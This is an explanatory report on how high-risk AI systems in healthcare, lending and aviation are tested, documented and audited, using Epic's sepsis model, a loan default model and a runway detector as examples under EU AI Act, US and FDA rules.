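# Testing, documentation and audit requirements for high-risk AI in healthcare, banking and aviation

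## What has to be shown before an AI system is trusted

Hospitals and banks use artificial intelligence for decisions in which a mistake can injure people or deny them something they need, and aircraft manufacturers are developing it for the cockpit. Laws and regulators impose stricter duties on many of these uses. Systems subject to such duties are called high-risk AI systems, a term that EU law defines as a legal category. The duties vary by country and sector, but they share a core requirement. Before a system goes into use, a named organisation must produce evidence that it works, document that evidence and let someone else examine it. Many of the duties continue after release, because a system that worked at launch can stop working when the conditions around it change.

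### Three example systems

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. It contributes to up to half of all deaths in US hospitals, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances of survival. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes the hospital's threshold. The second version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, according to company figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

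A missed case of sepsis can delay treatment. Conlon, Seelye and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, examined the records of 29,647 patients at 67 hospitals. They counted antibiotics as timely if they came within three hours for patients with low blood pressure and within five hours for the rest. After adjustment for severity of illness and presenting symptoms, patients who received timely antibiotics were less likely to die within 30 days. The study was observational, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. False alarms do harm more slowly, by taking up nurses' and doctors' attention and leading them to ignore later alerts.

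A loan default model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. If the estimate is too low, the bank loses money and the borrower takes on a debt they cannot afford. If it is too high, the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, or charges them too much. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* that credit scores govern access to housing, education and working capital, so an unjust refusal can deprive the applicant of far more than the loan. Such a mistake is also hard to detect, because the bank never learns whether the person it turned away would have repaid.

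The third system uses a camera on an aircraft to find the runway during a landing approach. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design with three stages. A machine-learning model draws a box around the runway in the camera image, a second stage locates the runway's corners inside that box, and a geometric calculation uses the corners to work out the aircraft's position. If the first stage draws the box around a taxiway or the wrong one of two parallel runways, the computed position is also wrong, at a time when the aircraft is close to the ground and there is little time to correct the error. No airline flies with such a system yet. Airbus (2026) describes its vision-based landing work as in the research phase and far from commercial certification.

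### How developers train and test a model

A programmer makes a conventional program flag sepsis by writing rules, such as one that raises an alert if the temperature is above one value and the blood pressure is below another. In machine learning, the developer collects past cases with known outcomes and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Epic's second model is made of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient. The training procedure adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. An engineer with access to the model could read every tree without finding a rule that anyone had intended.

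The "known outcomes" are approximations too. Lenders use whether a borrower defaulted as a stand-in for creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly. In the sepsis study, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if organ function worsened around the time doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, so they did not count cases that no doctor recognised or treated.

A model can do well on its training cases by memorising them, so developers measure its performance on test data, which they keep out of training. Shoeibi and colleagues split the 2013 records of LendingClub, an online lending platform, into 107,843 loans for training and 26,961 for testing. Bougacha and colleagues divided their runway images by airport, using about half of 260 airports for training and the rest for testing. If they had shuffled the individual images instead, pictures of the same runway would have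 appeared in both sets, and a model could have passed by recognising a place it had already seen.

One common test score is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For the sepsis model, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts when the condition is rare. At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, the model reached 0.92, but sepsis occurred in fewer than 2 in 100 of the hospital visits analyzed. At a threshold that catches 60% of the cases, 1,000 visits would produce about 11 correct alerts and about 40 false ones, and the model would still miss 7 cases.

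It is impossible to test an AI system on every input it could receive. Hauer (2024) gives this as one reason why older ways of regulating software fit AI badly, in *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*. The runway images measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the number of different images of that size in ordinary digital colour has more than seven million digits. A test covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and its result applies to real use only to the extent that the tested inputs resemble those the system will encounter.

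### Another hospital, another economy, another airport

The data an AI system receives in use often does not closely resemble the data on which developers built and tested it. This difference is called distribution shift.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model, based on data from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled results from outside researchers and found an AUROC of 0.65. The second version does better, but its performance still varies between hospitals. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more patients with sepsis.

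All four sites had already adjusted the model to their own past records before switching it on, so local tuning had not removed the differences. The researchers point to the patients, since those at large referral hospitals are more complex and more often develop sepsis late in their stay. They also point to hospital routine, because the model cannot score reliably in the first hour without a blood count, and this affected 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

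A lending model can become less reliable simply because time passes. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) lists economic cycles, new regulation, demographic change and the effects of the model's own decisions among the causes. Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on loans from 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted, and applied them to loans from 2016, of which 23.3% did. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their probabilities missed the observed default rates by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, which matters to a bank that uses them to set interest rates. A single upward correction removed most of the error, but calculating it required the 2016 outcomes, which no lender has when it grants a loan. The researchers could not establish why defaults rose. The public data leave out loans that were still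 running, so some of the rise may come from the way the records were selected.

In an older and more troubling case, the meaning of the data changed. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) fitted a default model to US subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2000 and found that it underpredicted defaults on loans issued from 2001 onwards. Lenders had begun to sell most of their loans to investors, who saw only recorded facts such as the credit score, so the lenders had less reason to find out anything else, such as whether a borrower was about to lose a job. A borrower in 2005 was therefore not the same risk as a borrower with the same score in 1998. In a comparable test entirely within the earlier period, the average error was close to zero, so a bank that had tested its model that way would have had good reason to trust it. Falling house prices explain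 some of the later failure, but about half of the prediction error remained after the paper allowed for them and refitted the model on more recent loans.

A change of image source alone can make the runway detector perform badly. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same approaches with five tools, three based on satellite maps and two on flight simulators. A model trained only on images from one simulator, X-Plane, did well on X-Plane images of unfamiliar airports but badly on images from every other source. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. Because all five are computer-generated, the experiment doesn't show how any of the models would perform with a real camera.

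The same researchers limit their results in advance to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which engineers design a system to work and show that it does. Theirs covers approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, within set angles and in ideal weather. It excludes fog, so a good score is no reason to trust the detector in fog.

### Verification, validation and accountability

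Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need in real use. A single test score tends to blur the two. (Banks use "validation" more broadly, for the whole independent review of a model.) A sepsis model could meet a specification that demanded an AUROC of 0.80 and still be useless on the ward if its alerts came only after doctors had ordered antibiotics. Wong and colleagues tested for this by evaluating only predictions made before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. The second Epic model still performed fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted. The study did not set out to determine whether fewer patients died as a result.

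This work usually falls to the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, or the deployer, which uses it. Epic is a provider and the hospital is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own default model is both. The EU's AI Act gives duties to each, though most fall on providers, as Smuha (2025) explains in her introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The roles are harder to separate in practice. If Epic supplies the model, and the hospital tunes it on local records and picks the threshold, either party's choices may cause the model to miss a patient.

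Algorithmic accountability means that a named party must give evidence about a system and answer for its results. Hauer takes the underlying idea from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Each part is necessary, so a company that publishes a test report is being open but is not yet accountable if nobody is in a position to question the report or act on the answers.

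### Product, institution and process

In medicine, the regulator or another outside body reviews the product. The maker states the device's intended use, meaning what it does and for which patients, and the reviewer weighs the evidence against that statement. This approach suits a scanner or an implant that works much the same everywhere better than it suits a sepsis alert, for which the right threshold was 14 in one health system and 37 in another. For such an alert, the hospital has to supply much of the remaining proof. Software goes through this review only if the law treats it as a medical device.

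Bank supervisors mainly oversee the institution rather than each model. They approve some of the models banks use to calculate their capital, but for most models they check whether the bank knows which models it runs, has people independent of the developers to challenge them, and acts on what those people find. This keeps the checking close to the data and lets it continue for as long as the model is in use. The mortgage case shows a weakness in this approach, because if lenders across a market change their behaviour at the same time, each bank can review its own model carefully and still share the same error.

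Aviation authorities certify both the design and the process that produced it. Catastrophic failures must be so rare that no practical number of test flights could demonstrate it, so authorities expect the developer to trace each safety requirement to a part of the design and then to a test. Machine learning prevents this tracing because no line of code corresponds to "recognise the runway". Regulators are still working on a replacement. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed general standards for AI assurance, and that rules for individual areas of aviation are to follow.

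### The chain of evidence

In all three sectors the evidence builds up in roughly the same order.

1. Classify the system. Its purpose, and the harm that an error could do, determine which rules apply and how much proof they demand.
2. Test it on data that played no part in training, drawn from the places and conditions in which people will use it.
3. Document the data, the tests and the known limits, in enough detail for an outsider to retrace the work.
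4. Assess threats. Ordinary tests assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail, so the developer also has to consider who might tamper with the training data or feed the system misleading inputs.
5. Have it checked by someone who did not build it. Depending on the sector and the risk, that may be a separate team in the same company, an outside auditor or a public authority.
6. Monitor it in use, by comparing its outputs with what later happens to the patients, loans or landings. If the hospital changes its threshold or the bank retrains its model, the work goes back to the second step.

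## Cross-sector laws on high-risk AI: what they cover and require

Sector regulators set most of the duties on AI in hospitals, banks and aircraft. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds common requirements for high-risk systems across sectors, but these do not apply yet. The United States has no federal equivalent. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one before the original took effect.

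### Two routes into the high-risk category

The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and a low measured error rate does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current law.

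Article 6(1) covers products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk under this provision if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or a part whose failure would endanger them. Since July 2026 the Act has excluded components that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends, unless their failure would put someone at risk.

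Article 6(2) covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, law enforcement and credit scoring, whether or not a regulated product is involved. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm and does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The provider must document its judgment that the system qualifies and register the system in an EU database. Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines this exception is narrow and excludes any system that profiles people.

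### The three example systems under the Act

A sepsis alert sold in the EU as a medical device is high-risk under Article 6(1). EU device law requires most software that informs diagnosis or treatment to be reviewed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated to assess products, so the alert meets both of the article's conditions. Device law is listed in Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act applies directly, so the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its device review. If the maker also intends the alert to sort patients in an emergency department, the alert falls under Annex III too, but the maker still follows the device procedure.

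The loan default model is high-risk under Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. This category excludes models that score only corporate borrowers. If a model scores individuals, it does not qualify for the Article 6(3) exception, because estimating whether someone will repay is a form of profiling. The lender or software company that provides the model can carry out the conformity assessment itself.

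Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore run a credit-scoring model and a fraud-detection model on the same customer's records and have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements only for the first, even though a false fraud alert can also block the customer's access to money. The preamble to the Act also excludes models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements from the high-risk category. A model that predicts loan defaults for both capital calculations and lending decisions is high-risk because of its role in lending.

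The Act affects the runway detector less directly. EU aviation law is listed in Section B of Annex I, and almost none of the Act applies directly to products covered by that section. Instead, Article 108 amends the aviation regulation to require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. The detector's maker would therefore have to follow aviation rules, for which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is still preparing specifications.

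### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The core requirements are in seven articles. The table applies them to the loan default model.

| Article | What the provider must do | Example for the default model |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life | Work out which applicants the model might wrongly refuse, and decide what remaining risk is acceptable |
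| 10, data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors; examine them for bias | Check whether past borrowers resemble the people now applying |
| 11, technical documentation | Describe the design, data and tests before release, and keep the file current | Record how developers chose and tested the model |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logging | Let an investigator trace what happened before a run of odd scores |
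| 13, information for deployers | Supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Tell a bank that buys the model which borrowers it suits |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Give loan officers enough information to reject a score |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and maintain it | Compare predicted default rates with actual ones, and protect the model from tampering |

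Article 10 is directly relevant to distribution shift. It requires data that reflect the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. A provider whose sepsis model needs very different alert thresholds at different hospitals would have to explain how its data cover all those hospitals.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but providers choose these themselves. They must then state the accuracy achieved in the instructions for use. If a sepsis model produced mostly false alerts, as Epic's would at MetroHealth, its provider could report that in full. An assessor who found the performance inadequate would have no legal minimum to cite, and another assessor could accept the same evidence.

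The omission is reasonable because the Act covers exam marking and border control as well as medicine, and no single number would suit them all. Even within sepsis prediction, the tolerable rate of false alerts depends on how many nurses are available to respond. But "appropriate" must still be turned into a test that a product can fail, and the Act leaves most of that work to technical standards.

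Other articles require deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it performs. A bank that uses a credit model on individuals must also assess the effect on their fundamental rights before first use. It can reuse relevant parts of its assessment under data protection law.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Following one is voluntary, but a provider that does so gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider that uses other methods has to prove that they are good enough.

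In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The briefing gives the extended deadline as August 2025. A Council of the EU timeline gives August 2026, but most of the standards were still unfinished then.

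To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote that normally precedes publication if national members support a draft at the consultation stage. They then leave comments from the consultation for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Companies could get a standard to work with sooner, but the first edition could be published with known objections unresolved.

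One standard, EN 18286, has gained legal effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning the company's procedures for designing, checking and maintaining its AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as "not specific to any sector". The maker of a sepsis alert can use the standard to show that the company has a sound testing procedure, but it does not set how well the alert has to perform.

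The standards for Articles 9 to 15 are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for consultation in May 2026, as did its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), which lists a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The Commission must then check the final text against the Act before citing it. It cited EN 18286 three months after that standard was adopted. If the January date holds and citation takes as long again, providers of credit models would have a cited cybersecurity standard about seven months before their duties begin.

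Private associations write these standards, which will determine much of what the law means in practice. This has drawn the attention of the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards are developed, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

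### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late standards and to many national authorities not yet being in place. Systems listed in Annex III, including the default model, must now comply from 2 December 2027. Systems in the products listed in Annex I, including the sepsis alert, have until 2 August 2028.

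The Commission originally proposed that the duties start only once standards were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late again, as Paul, Weiss point out. Companies will know when they must comply, but may still not know exactly what compliance involves.

The Act's requirements will apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design changes significantly after that date. One lawful sale before then is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave a model unchanged, but the US mortgage case showed that a model that predicts mortgage defaults can become badly wrong without any change to its design.

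The Omnibus also widened permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. A bank that buys a credit model can now use such data to check the model for bias, provided that this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The bank must delete the sensitive data when it has corrected the bias or when the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first.

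### Machinery, medical devices and duplicated duties

The hardest negotiations concerned products that already have their own safety laws. Legislators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but disagreement over Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq (2026), a legal news service. They eventually moved machinery from Section A of the annex to Section B, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly, but they kept medical devices in Section A. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), supporters of moving machinery argued that two layers of law would duplicate duties and hinder innovation.

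Device makers can also argue that the AI Act duplicates rules they already follow. The company behind a sepsis alert, for example, already has to run a quality management system, assess risks, keep a technical file, satisfy a notified body and watch for problems after sale. The AI Act requires each of these again in its own terms. Even if the substance is identical, the company has to compare the two sets of rules line by line and show an assessor that one procedure satisfies both, and a small company may struggle to pay for that work.

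In response, the preamble to the Omnibus states that the Act adds to product law without duplicating it, because the Act covers risks particular to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. It also notes that companies can include the AI checks in their existing risk and quality systems. This response is persuasive on data, because Article 10 explicitly requires training data to represent the patients and setting for which a hospital will use the model, while a general duty to make a device safe and effective does not. It is less persuasive on quality management and documentation, where the two laws require much the same thing.

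If medical devices moved to Section B, the loss of protection would depend on what replaced the Act. For machinery, the Commission must write new safety requirements that reflect those of the AI Act, give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, it only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules, and it has no deadline. Medical devices could therefore keep nearly the same duties under a different law if they followed the machinery model, but could go for years without any such duties if they followed the aviation model.

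In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate revision of the device regulations. The Omnibus did not make that change. Unless Parliament and the Council adopt it through the revision, the Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly to devices from August 2028.

In the meantime, the Omnibus offers a compromise for everything still in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify requirements in the AI Act that it can limit because product law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit them only if the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission will have to compare the two laws requirement by requirement, which should show how much they overlap. It must also publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of procedures.

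### Attempts at a cross-sector law in the United States

Members of the US Congress have tried since 2019 to pass an Algorithmic Accountability Act. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the current Senate version, S. 2164, in June 2025, and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the House version, H.R. 5511, that September. The bills would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to require companies to assess the effects of automated systems used in important decisions about people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) lists finances, health care, employment, education and housing among the areas covered.

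The House bill would require companies with revenue above $50 million to test their systems before and after launch and report to the agency, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 5511* (2026). The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), also provides for a public repository and leaves states free to pass their own laws. The bills would cover a large lender's default model but not the runway detector, because the detector is not used to decide anyone's access to a service. Unlike a medical device in the EU, a system covered by these bills would not need an outside body's approval before release.

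Neither bill has left its first committee. LegiScan's tracking page *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) shows the Senate version in the commerce committee, and LegiScan shows the House version in the energy and commerce committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those involved in consequential decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and health care. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and carry out an annual impact assessment. After a delay, the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

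Colorado's original AI Act will never take effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted at the time that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay that date.

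Colorado's new law drops the "high-risk" category and covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision. Companies must disclose their use of these tools and keep records, but they no longer owe the duty of care or have to make annual impact assessments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the law voids contract terms that would make one company cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory use of these tools, so a software vendor and a bank would each have to answer for their own part in an unfair refusal.

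The same firm lists special accommodations for creditors, health organisations covered by federal privacy law, and medical devices regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. These groups include the likely makers and users of the default model and the sepsis alert. Their main duties to test a model still come from federal banking and medical device regulators.

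## Testing medical AI before it reaches patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and software can count as a device. By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through a route that does not normally require a clinical trial. Other clinical software never goes through FDA review.

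### Which software the FDA reviews

The FDA has authority over software only if the software meets the legal definition of a device. In 2016 Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness, patient records and the storage or display of data. The Act also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and it must not analyse medical images or signals.

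A sepsis alert is hard to classify under this test. It advises a professional, which favours exclusion. But a nurse cannot easily retrace a score that comes from a long series of decision trees, and a patient with sepsis may need treatment before she could do so. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a device. By then Epic's first model had reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. The agency revised this guidance in January 2026, and the Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent approach as somewhat deregulatory in certain cases.

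Models that hospitals build for themselves pose a further difficulty because no company sells them. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the law should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

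### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA puts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk). Makers of devices in every class must follow general rules on registration, quality management and reporting harmful events. The class largely determines which of three routes a device takes to market.

| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker has to show |
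|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Most Class II devices | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate |
| De Novo request | New types of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate | General rules, plus any special ones for that type of device, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | The device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right, with clinical evidence |

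More than 96% of AI devices have gone through 510(k), according to an American Hospital Association figure reported in 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment staff. Most of the rest went through De Novo, and only a few went through premarket approval.

The De Novo route creates predicates for later devices. In April 2024 the FDA used it to authorise its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the US company Prenosis. The maker of a similar product can now file a 510(k) comparing that product with ImmunoScore.

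In a 510(k) review, the FDA compares a new device's intended use, technology and test results with those of an earlier device, called the predicate. This spares companies from proving again what the FDA has already accepted, and it gets modest improvements to hospitals quickly. But equivalence shows only that the new device is about as good as the predicate. If nobody ever tested whether the predicate helped patients, the comparison doesn't show whether the new device does. The two devices may also have been tested on different patients, so they may not be equally accurate even if their scores match.

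A petition seeking less review asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) notification, including programs that mark suspected disease on scans. The American College of Radiology (2026), a professional association for radiologists and related specialists, filed comments on the petition in February. The Congressional Research Service notes that opponents of new legislation cite the FDA's power to grant exemptions as evidence that existing law is flexible enough.

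### How a typical study works

A medical device's intended use determines which patients belong in a study of it. Suppose a company makes software that marks suspected breast cancer on mammograms, for radiologists who screen women without symptoms. A study of women who had already found a lump would provide little evidence of how well the software works in screening, because their tumours tend to be larger and easier to see.

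The company then assembles a test set from data not used in training, preferably from clinics that supplied no training data. Fewer than 1 in 100 screening mammograms show cancer, so companies often add cancer cases to avoid collecting tens of thousands of images.

Each test image needs a correct answer, called the reference standard, to compare with the software's output. A biopsy can establish whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and a clear mammogram a year or more later can confirm that a woman had no cancer. Many conditions have no such test, so a panel of specialists decides. Specialists disagree, so the software's measured accuracy depends partly on how the study resolves their disagreements. Sepsis has no definitive test either, and the same model can look better or worse depending on how researchers define it.

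Researchers first measure stand-alone performance, which is how well the software's output matches the reference standard without a human involved. In radiology, a radiologist makes the final decision and may dismiss a correct mark or accept a wrong one, so a reader study measures how well radiologists perform with the software. In a common design, several radiologists read every case twice, once with the software and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the images. They may perform differently in a busy clinic, because they know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers in the study and may suspect that the set contains an unusual number of cancers.

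### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the percentage of patients with the disease whom the device flags. Specificity is the percentage of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the alarm threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so judging a device requires both figures.

If a device detects 90 of 100 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 90%. A different 100 cancers would probably have given a slightly different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. In this example, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. If the company had set a minimum sensitivity of 85%, this study would not establish that the device meets it. Detecting 900 of 1,000 cancers would, because the interval would narrow to between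 88% and 92%.

Doctors and patients usually need to know how likely it is that a patient has the disease when the device raises an alarm. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose a device has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
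|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are true, because the device wrongly flags one healthy person in ten and healthy people outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since 99.9% of the people without one are free of the disease.

If 20% of the people had the disease, about 69% of the same device's alarms would be correct. A study with extra disease cases therefore makes the predictive value look much higher than it will be in a clinic, unless the researchers recalculate it for a realistic mix of patients.

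### Results by patient group

A device can perform well overall but badly for one group of patients. Dense breast tissue, for example, makes tumours harder to see on a mammogram. If a device detected 95% of 900 cancers in women with less dense tissue and 60% of 100 cancers in women with dense tissue, its overall sensitivity would be 91.5%. The company could truthfully report that figure without revealing that the device missed 40% of the cancers in women with dense tissue.

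Researchers therefore break results down by age, sex, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and scanner make. Each group contains fewer cases, so the estimates are less precise. If the device detects 9 of 10 cancers in a small group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%, which is compatible with both poor and excellent performance. A company has to recruit enough patients from each important group from the start, which may take years for rare diseases.

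### How much evidence authorised devices had

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's public documents for 692 devices and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, published in 2025, covered 903 devices. Just over half had a clinical performance study reported in public records, and about a quarter were explicitly reported to have had none. Most of the studies analysed existing records, and only 2% were randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients receive care with the device. Less than a third of the studies gave results or data by sex, and about a quarter did so by age group. These figures leave out any evidence that companies gave the FDA in confidence.

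A later census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and found three that researchers had tested for their effect on patients' health. It used an automated search of a database of medical papers and links to registered trials from the FDA's device pages. It may have missed trials that hospitals ran later under a different product name, but only a great many missed trials would change the overall result.

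Whether testing on past records is enough depends on the device. For a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber on a scan, comparing its measurements with those of experts may be enough. The value of a sepsis alert depends on whether nurses notice it, whether doctors trust it and whether treatment then starts sooner, none of which can be tested on past records. When the FDA asked for advice on monitoring in 2025, it noted that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions, Medical Device Network reported.

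### The first large outside test of Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals across the United States were already using Epic's first sepsis model when University of Michigan researchers published a large independent test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the university's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, far below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

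The researchers used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. At that setting the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. It generated alerts for 18% of all hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what the staff already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

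The study covered only one health system, and Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to local patients, as a hospital should before using it. Epic nevertheless changed the model. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that the company was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own records. The new version also relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A model that uses these orders can appear to predict sepsis when it is partly detecting that a doctor already suspects the condition.

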